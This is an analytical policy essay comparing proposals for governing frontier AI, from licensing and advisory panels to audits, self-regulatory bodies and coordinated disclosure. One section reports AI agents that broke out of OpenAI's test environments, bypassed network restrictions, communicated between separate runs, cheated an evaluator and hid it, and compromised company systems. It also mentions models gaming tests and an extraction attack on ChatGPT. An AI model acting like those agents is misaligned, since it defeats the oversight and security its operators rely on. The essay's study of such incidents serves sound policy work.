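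Requiring developers to disclose information to the public is harder than it looks. Some proposals would require information that nobody has, such as a reliable account of why a large model gave a particular answer. Even simple facts can be hard to collect. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI, and at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. The border agency initially left out its face-scanning system.

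Registering AI models gives the government information, but it requires a rule about which models count, and companies can design around such a rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell below the limit. Developers might similarly alter a model so that it fails a test of ability but keeps most of what it can do. Some developers will not comply at all. In one sample of clinical trials that researchers had to register, almost 55% broke the federal reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to penalise anyone.

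A licensing regulator would also have to decide what a model must do to pass. Car safety tests imitate common crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, sometimes to repair a fault. The regulator would have to say which updates need a new licence, and requiring one too often would delay repairs. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a licensing scheme could take months or years to establish and might impede useful safety research.

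An audit needs an agreed standard, and for many goals none exists. New York City twice delayed enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring software, after many people asked what the law required. A narrow standard can also mislead, since an employer may satisfy a rule about the proportion of each group it selects by discarding the information that best predicts job performance.

Several of these examples show weak enforcement rather than a faulty tool. The clinical trials register might have worked better if officials had imposed the penalties available to them, which is as much an argument for a stronger regulator as against one. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical AI governance, accepts that gaps in tools and expertise could make regulation counterproductive, and proposes filling those gaps with targeted research and more technical staff in government. Guha and colleagues want developers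 to report harmful incidents and an institution to oversee private auditors, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Someone in government would have to receive the reports and supervise that institution, so their case is against a superregulator and hasty licensing more than against public oversight.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose an alternative they call resilience, in which governments prepare society for accidents and misuse. They expect AI to change the world as earlier general technologies did, with people remaining in control. They oppose "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful models in few hands, because they consider it infeasible and likely to backfire.

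The Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists four ways governments can build resilience: protecting democratic institutions, developing the technical and policy skills needed for defence, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and adopting measures suited to AI that stays under human control. Repairing flaws in a hospital's software, for example, makes the hospital harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses, while a licensing rule protects it only if the rule covers every sufficiently capable model.

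Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, roughly the middle of the range they consider possible. Supporters of a regulator worry mainly about the worst outcomes, so the two sides can agree on the median and still disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic restrictions would do great damage if AI turns out to be normal. The dispute then depends on which mistake would be worse and how likely each is. Conversely, *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI as merely a new tool but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down would weaken America's defences while its adversaries advanced.

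They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. Stephen Downes, commenting on the essay, quotes three further complaints about extraordinary interventions: they tend to respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for it, and they bypass the normal processes of government. The last complaint applies more to an emergency order than to a regulator set up by statute.

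Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the alternative has a serious weakness, since it requires many more people and institutions to act. They blame a sluggish federal government for the lack of investment so far and warn that officials who neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. A supporter of regulation could accept all of this and conclude that a regulator is needed to allow time to build resilience.

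Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, supports a similar policy because he thinks AI rules would be hard to enforce. He argues that inspectors can look for uranium plants, but a company training a model on rented computers looks much like one forecasting the weather. A laboratory that disliked American supervision could also move abroad or publish its model's weights, and no American regulator has authority over foreign developers. Moving abroad might help a laboratory less than he suggests, since a country can also regulate what foreign companies sell within its borders, but his point about published weights is harder to answer.

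Even so, Koonin would require laboratories in the United States to record their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to open those records to a designated government body. He sees merit in letting that body demand safeguards before a problem becomes a crisis. His argument counts against licensing and against hopes of controlling AI worldwide, but it is compatible with a domestic regulator that has substantial powers.

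### Critics who want more control

AI Now, unlike the free-market critics, wants a regulator strong enough to challenge some of the world's largest companies, but it argues in its study of the FDA that copying that agency for AI would be difficult. The FDA's power comes from controlling which products enter the market, and AI has no comparable point of entry for every product. Walmart develops AI for its own use, and many other companies adapt models they have bought, so legislators would first have to decide which companies are in the AI market.

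A threshold based on computing power would reduce the number of models a regulator had to cover, but AI Now objects that the risk depends heavily on where people use a model. The threshold in the 2023 American executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, was just high enough to exclude every system then in operation.

The courts are a further obstacle. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a developer challenged a regulator's view of what counts as a "frontier" model, a judge would now decide the question afresh. AI Now advises Congress to give any new agency explicit authority to interpret such terms, but warns that courts might still find that Congress had delegated too much power.

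In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzan Ali of Vanderbilt University would rely more on the methods that governments have used to regulate railways and other utilities. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. Ali suggests making them treat customers equally and let their services work with competitors' services, and separating parts of their businesses if necessary. These measures address concentrated power, which a licensing scheme might increase, but they would do little to show whether a particular model was safe.

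### "No FDA for AI"

In July 2026 the White House ruled out a licensing agency. Sriram Krishnan, its outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" by requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", and that the administration did not pick winners and losers. Koonin notes that the June executive order had already barred officials from treating its voluntary testing framework as authority for compulsory licensing.

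Yet the government was already holding models back without a licensing agency. A few weeks before Krishnan spoke, it had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Opponents of a regulator can condemn those interventions too without contradicting themselves. But if they want to leave AI to the courts and general law, they also need a way to stop a future administration from repeating them.

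## The case for expert bodies that advise and do not command

When the White House held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, senators complained that its standards for judging risk were opaque. A licensing agency is one answer to that complaint, and a more modest one is a body of experts that publishes the evidence and leaves the decision to elected politicians.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed such a body shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments. According to GRIP's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*, computer scientists would run the new panel, rather than diplomats or political appointees. It would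 regularly assess what AI could do and what was coming, but would not carry out original research or make policy. Schmidt and Suleyman thought these limits would protect it from conflicts of interest.

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues propose something similar but more elaborate in *The world needs a global AI observatory*. Their observatory would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects on society. It would also publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years. Governments would decide how to act on this information.

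### Why stop at advice

The main argument for limiting expert bodies to advice is that science can't settle how much risk to accept. Suppose experts estimate that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and that it would also bring several medicines to patients years earlier. More research might lower the estimate to 1 in 5,000, but no experiment can show whether the benefits justify the risk. Voters can remove a government that makes this judgment badly, but not an expert panel.

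Advice is also quicker to arrange than regulation, because nobody has to agree on powers, penalties or appeals. Governments announced the International AI Safety Report, a summary of research on advanced AI, at the Bletchley summit, and an interim version appeared six months later. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Much of this advantage disappears when many governments must agree on the advisory body. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, but its first report did not come out until July 2026.

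Engineers are also more candid with outsiders who can't fine their employer, which helps advisers. American aviation relies partly on the same principle. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power over them, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reported it promptly. But waiving penalties encourages reporting only if a regulator can impose them, so the example supports an adviser alongside a regulator more than an adviser alone. Mulgan and colleagues also seem to doubt that goodwill is enough. They write that much about AI remains opaque, "often deliberately", and would give employees incentives to report harmful or illegal conduct.

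### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is close to what Schmidt and Suleyman had in mind. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. He has an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the UK government, the panel includes academics and officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser. A separate writing team does most of the work.

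The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. The advisory panel commented on a draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers had full discretion over the content. A government can therefore dispute a finding but can't remove it. The report lists its contributors' affiliations and the companies that reviewed it. This gives readers some protection against hidden interests, though less than full disclosure of each person's finances would.

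The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) sets the rules for handling disagreement in the report. The report should explain where and why experts disagree, and it may record dissenting views if attempts at consensus fail. The chair has the final decision. The contributors hold varied opinions. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose drastic restrictions on AI, both worked on the 2026 edition, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

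Governments have no duty to act on the report, and it makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. By design, the report leaves ministers to decide whether to delay releases in response, which is difficult for those with few technical staff.

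An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly, so the team also publishes shorter updates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management three months before the full second edition. The report still depends heavily on one government. Britain agreed to provide the report's secretariat, which is based partly in the AI Security Institute, until the participating countries find what the UK government calls a suitable long-term international home.

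### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their remit excludes military AI.

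Before the Assembly settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a different one in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wanted a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government to write the annual report, and a council of 40 governments to approve it. Industry would have had its own advisory council, and up to three people with industry ties could have joined each working group. Any government on the council could have added a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority could have changed the text.

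Twenty-seven governments could therefore have rewritten a scientific finding. Morse and colleagues accepted that risk because they expected governments to take more notice of a report they had approved. They preferred a two-thirds vote to the IPCC's consensus so that a few objectors couldn't delay an annual report on a fast-moving subject.

The Assembly did nearly the opposite on both points. No council of governments approves the panel's findings, and people with ties to industry or government may sit on it. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector and government among the members' backgrounds. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

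The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish panel members' declarations of interest. A critique in Tech Policy Press compares how other bodies handle them. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critique recommends itemised disclosure for each member of the AI panel. Disclosure matters more because the resolution encourages companies and foundations, as well as states, to support the panel with voluntary contributions, although these must be public.

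The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the appointments in February 2026 were put to a vote. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. The American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine abstained, and according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, it was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

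The American objection fits the panel poorly, because the panel has no authority over anyone. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they present its annual report at a meeting on AI governance that lasts two days at most. American hostility could still weaken the panel, since many of the companies whose information it needs are American.

### Findings and framing

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities. In September the panel focused on one case, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's summary of its brief, describes how the agents got round network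 restrictions and communicated between supposedly separate runs, with no human directing the individual steps. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The panel had no power to inspect OpenAI or Hugging Face. It relied on their disclosures, an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research.

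The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable ones, but it didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but recommended none of them.

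In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) deny that the panel's treatment of the incident was neutral. The obvious remedy is technical research if the main problem was that the agents had the wrong goals, but holding the company liable if the main problem was that it ran dangerous tests with poor security. They argue that the panel favoured the technical reading through its choice of case and its language, for instance by writing that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of their group.

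The complaint is partly unfair. The panel's press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to companies' deliberate choices about training and deployment, and it discusses liability and its limits. But Tucker and colleagues identify a real weakness in the idea that experts supply facts and politicians supply values, because a panel that recommends nothing can still steer a government by choosing which facts to put first. A regulator's staff would make similar choices, though, and would have legal powers to back them.

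### An adviser that can raise an alarm

Regulators have more reason to listen to the EU's Scientific Panel than to either of these bodies. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, they must be independent of AI developers, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests.

Under Article 90, the panel may issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across Europe, or that a model is capable enough to belong in the Act's strictest category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate and may place the model in the strictest category, which brings heavier duties for the developer. If the panel lacks information, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the company.

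If panel members found that a model already on sale gives usable help with attacks on water treatment plants, they couldn't order the developer to do anything, and the Commission could decide to take no action. But officials would then have a reasoned warning in their files, and would find it hard to explain their inaction if an attack followed. The arrangement leaves the decision with the Commission but makes the experts harder to ignore. One drawback is that the Commission chooses the people who may later have to tell it that it has missed something.

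### A commission for Congress

In the United States, Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under President Biden, called in October 2026 for a temporary body. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission with six months to produce its first report. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. They would advise Congress on four matters:

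- what the federal government should do, and which abilities it needs to build
- what developers and users of AI must do, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allied countries should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Congress has set up a similar body before, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Its 2021 report warned that America was unprepared for competition in AI and recommended a cautious approach to regulation. Schmidt's background was likely to raise questions about whose interests the commission served, and a commission that included AI developers would be likely to face the same questions.

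Baird's favourite precedent is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then headed, spent six months designing ways for intelligence agencies to share information. Agencies began to adopt its ideas before the official 9/11 Commission took them up and Congress made them law. This shows that governments can act on advice quickly, but in this case a catastrophe had already convinced almost everyone that something must change. Baird also wants independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews straight away, and she expects the commission to help Congress draft regulation rather than substitute for it.

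### Should the tester be the regulator?

People who want a regulator can still want a separate body to do the testing. The question is a practical one in Britain, where the government has promised binding rules for the most powerful models and already has the AI Security Institute. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, report that some people would make the institute the regulator, while others fear that this would damage its cooperation with companies. That cooperation is valuable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that the institute started large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model.

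Ritchie and colleagues lean towards keeping the institute separate from the regulator, much as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is. They add that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach, which would make it harder for an institute with enforcement powers to work with American companies.

Keeping advisers separate from the regulator also leaves them freer to criticize it. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. Investigators can therefore blame a crash on a rule that the regulator wrote. An AI regulator that had cleared a model would have a reason to want later tests to find no faults, whereas a separate evaluator would have less to lose by reporting one.

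The case for combining testing and regulation in one body is that few people can test a frontier model well, and two public bodies would compete to hire them. A regulator without its own testers may not know which questions to ask, and may lose weeks waiting for someone else's results. The EU AI Office combines both roles. Combining them could also guarantee the testers access to models, but Parliament could do the same by giving a separate institute a legal right to test and leaving penalties to the regulator. Companies might then be less friendly to the institute.

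### What happened to the advice

The obvious objection to advisory bodies is that governments can ignore them. One test of this objection is the UN panel, which began as a recommendation from an earlier group of experts, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN members accepted the idea in September 2024. A March 2025 draft split the work between a 40-member advisory committee and a 20-member expert committee, and the final resolution merged them into one panel. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote but voted against appointing the panel's members six months later.

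Within two years, therefore, governments as a group did roughly what the experts had asked, but the country with the most influence over frontier AI turned against the result. The recommendation was also easy to accept because it cost companies nothing and required no government to change its laws. Advice to delay a profitable release would meet far more resistance.

A British example is less encouraging. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI proposed an international summit in London by the end of 2019. The government did not hold one until November 2023, at Bletchley Park. By then ChatGPT had alarmed the public, and Ritchie and colleagues recount that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed the idea on the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The committee saw the need early, but its advice probably did less to bring about the summit than those later events. Governments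 can also close advisory bodies. GRIP reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, complained to the Lords in 2023 that ministers had disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

A legislature can make advice harder to ignore without making it binding. The US transport secretary must answer the safety board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The UN resolution imposes no such duty on governments, which would have few recommendations to answer because the panel may not prescribe policy.

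## The case for independent audit and open correction

An advisory panel can describe a danger accurately without knowing whether any particular company kept its promises to address it. Independent audit and open correction would both provide that information without requiring a regulator to approve every model. Outside firms would audit companies against a written standard, and anyone competent could report an error and get a public answer.

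Many people support both independent audit and open correction, but the two have different requirements. An auditor needs credentials, a contract and confidential access, while an outside critic may have none of these and mainly needs protection from legal action by the company.

### The accounting model

The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies have already built much of what oversight requires. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies still need an outsider to confirm that such procedures took place. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier laboratories and a corps of auditors to check that each laboratory met it. He prefers this to a federal agency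 partly because the president could dismiss the agency's head.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers made the standard-setting board independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained the power to approve or reject the foundation's trustees, but no other power. The trustees choose the standard-setters, so the monitoring board's influence over any single rule is weak and indirect. More than 140 jurisdictions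 now require the standards.

An equivalent board for AI might require a developer to run certain tests before releasing a model, have someone outside the product team approve the results, and keep the records. An auditor would then check those records. The board would not need the power to block a model, and ministers could not tell it what to write.

The private board also depended on public power. It took 28 years to become independent, and did so because a regulator withheld something it wanted. Auditors have work because securities law makes listed companies publish audited accounts. An AI standard would need similar backing from a government, or perhaps from insurers and large customers who refused to deal with unaudited developers. Accountants also broadly agree on what they are measuring, whereas an AI auditor can more easily confirm that a test took place than judge whether it was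 any good.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, and would review companies including his own, Google DeepMind. AI companies would probably pay most of the costs, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, signs of deception, and attempts to get round safeguards.

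Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated tests, so a small but very capable model would count. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so companies couldn't train their models to pass them. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

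At that point the standards body would be a licensing regulator, and the companies it licensed would provide most of its funding. Hassabis would also let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough. Competitors who agreed privately to delay their products might break antitrust law, so federal supervision could be important.

Demis Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. The administration was already considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, the administration's new body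 would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, but Gadinis, writing two months later, says it would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed in between. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The choice of supervisor matters because a self-regulatory organisation without one is close to a trade association. FINRA, for example, derives its authority from the SEC.

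Vinh Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body modeled on FINRA could work but find several gaps in the proposals. Industry funding reminds them of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this concern by giving public members a majority on its board, although critics worry that those members acquire conflicts of interest over time. Vinh Nguyen and colleagues also say that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies, and that leaving access to each company's discretion would undermine the body's oversight.

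Their remedy is to separate three jobs that the FINRA plans combine. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be separate from both. This would reduce the companies' influence over what counts as safe, though someone would still have to raise the neutral funding every year.

### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

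Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a scheme called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show they have a method for achieving it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

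Running several methods side by side would partly answer the objection that a regulator's mistake binds every company, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The scheme works only if officials can tell which cheap checks are effective, and for rare disasters they may have few results to judge by.

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would put a version of this idea into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two committees. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorts them by size, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large"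 developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate kinds of check on AI developers. Every large developer would have to publish a safety policy, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to report whether it had followed the policy. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the policy was good enough. To meet that standard, the safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

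Under that definition, the verifier would have to weigh medical benefits against the chance of an epidemic, for example. Supporters of advisory bodies think only elected politicians should make that judgment, but here a private firm would make it under contract to the developer.

Suppose a very large developer receives a critical assessment on 1 June. The Commerce Department receives it at the same time, so the company can't hide it. By 15 June the company must tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. By 1 July the company must send the department a full response, including that opinion, and publish the assessment with secrets blacked out. Assessments would come at least every six months and would cover models that only the company's own staff use.

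A company that hid records from its verifier could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill does not list rejecting the verifier's advice as a punishable violation, although regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

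Verifiers would have unusual legal protection. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection like this, a small firm could probably never insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and few would enter the business. But the protection also removes one of the incentives that make ordinary auditors careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. A verifier whose approved models proved unsafe would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate repair and been ignored.

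Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising yet on frontier AI because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. OpenAI backs parts of it, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal requirement. The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers, because officials could raise the computation and spending thresholds but not lower them to take in smaller models that catch up. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers.

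### California's verifiers

California has moved first, though slowly. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the people who check AI. The first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what qualifies a firm as an independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the verifiers in an earlier version of the bill as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a developer goes beyond the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed that version.

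The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A developer might still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm may consider the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer that hires a verifier may pay market rates but may not tie the payment to the result.

The companion law covers a wider group of auditors, those who check compliance with California's AI rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of these auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Members of the public may report an auditor's misconduct. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the legislature softened this independence rule, and the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the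 company during the audit.

Formal rules of this kind leave out some of the ways a verifier depends on a developer. When the evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* adds that METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but few non-profit groups could have paid for that access themselves.

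### The White House accord

The arrangement closest to taking effect is also the loosest. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company made four commitments:

- to adopt robust internal controls on its frontier models
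- to have an internal team monitor those models
- to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- to have a committee of its own board review the auditors' reports

In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. The companies were already doing some of what they committed to, or had promised to.

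The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

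On this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, and each company writes its own standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment and could gain from stricter rules about who may offer it, but the accord does lack any counterpart to California's register or the FRONTIER Act's licences.

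None of the arrangements compared in the table is fully working yet. The companies have signed the accord but have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but there will be no designated verifiers until the state has written its criteria.

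| Arrangement | Who hires the auditor | Who sees the findings | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The company | The company and the Commerce Department; the public gets a redacted copy | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The company, from a licensed list | The company and the Commerce Department at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | Up to $1 million a day per violation; suspension of the model if the danger is imminent |
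| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants one | The company; the state receives yearly summaries of the verifier's methods | The verifier may lose its designation |

In every row, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. Other industries provide a good deal of evidence on whether auditors report truthfully under these conditions.

### Letting anyone find the error

Open correction begins with outsiders who find flaws without being hired to look for them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that ChatGPT, if asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow for a repair. In this practice, known as coordinated disclosure,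 the finder reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the details are then made public. Software companies have worked this way for decades.

AI companies have much less settled rules for receiving such reports. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to defeat them, which many companies' terms of use forbid, so a researcher who succeeds may lose the account the work depends on. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and a large group of co-authors asked companies to offer a "safe harbor," promising that people who tested models in good faith and followed disclosure rules would not be sued or lose their accounts.

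Public law provides only some of this protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could drop it. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety testers from a copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers sweeping immunity but give independent researchers nothing similar.

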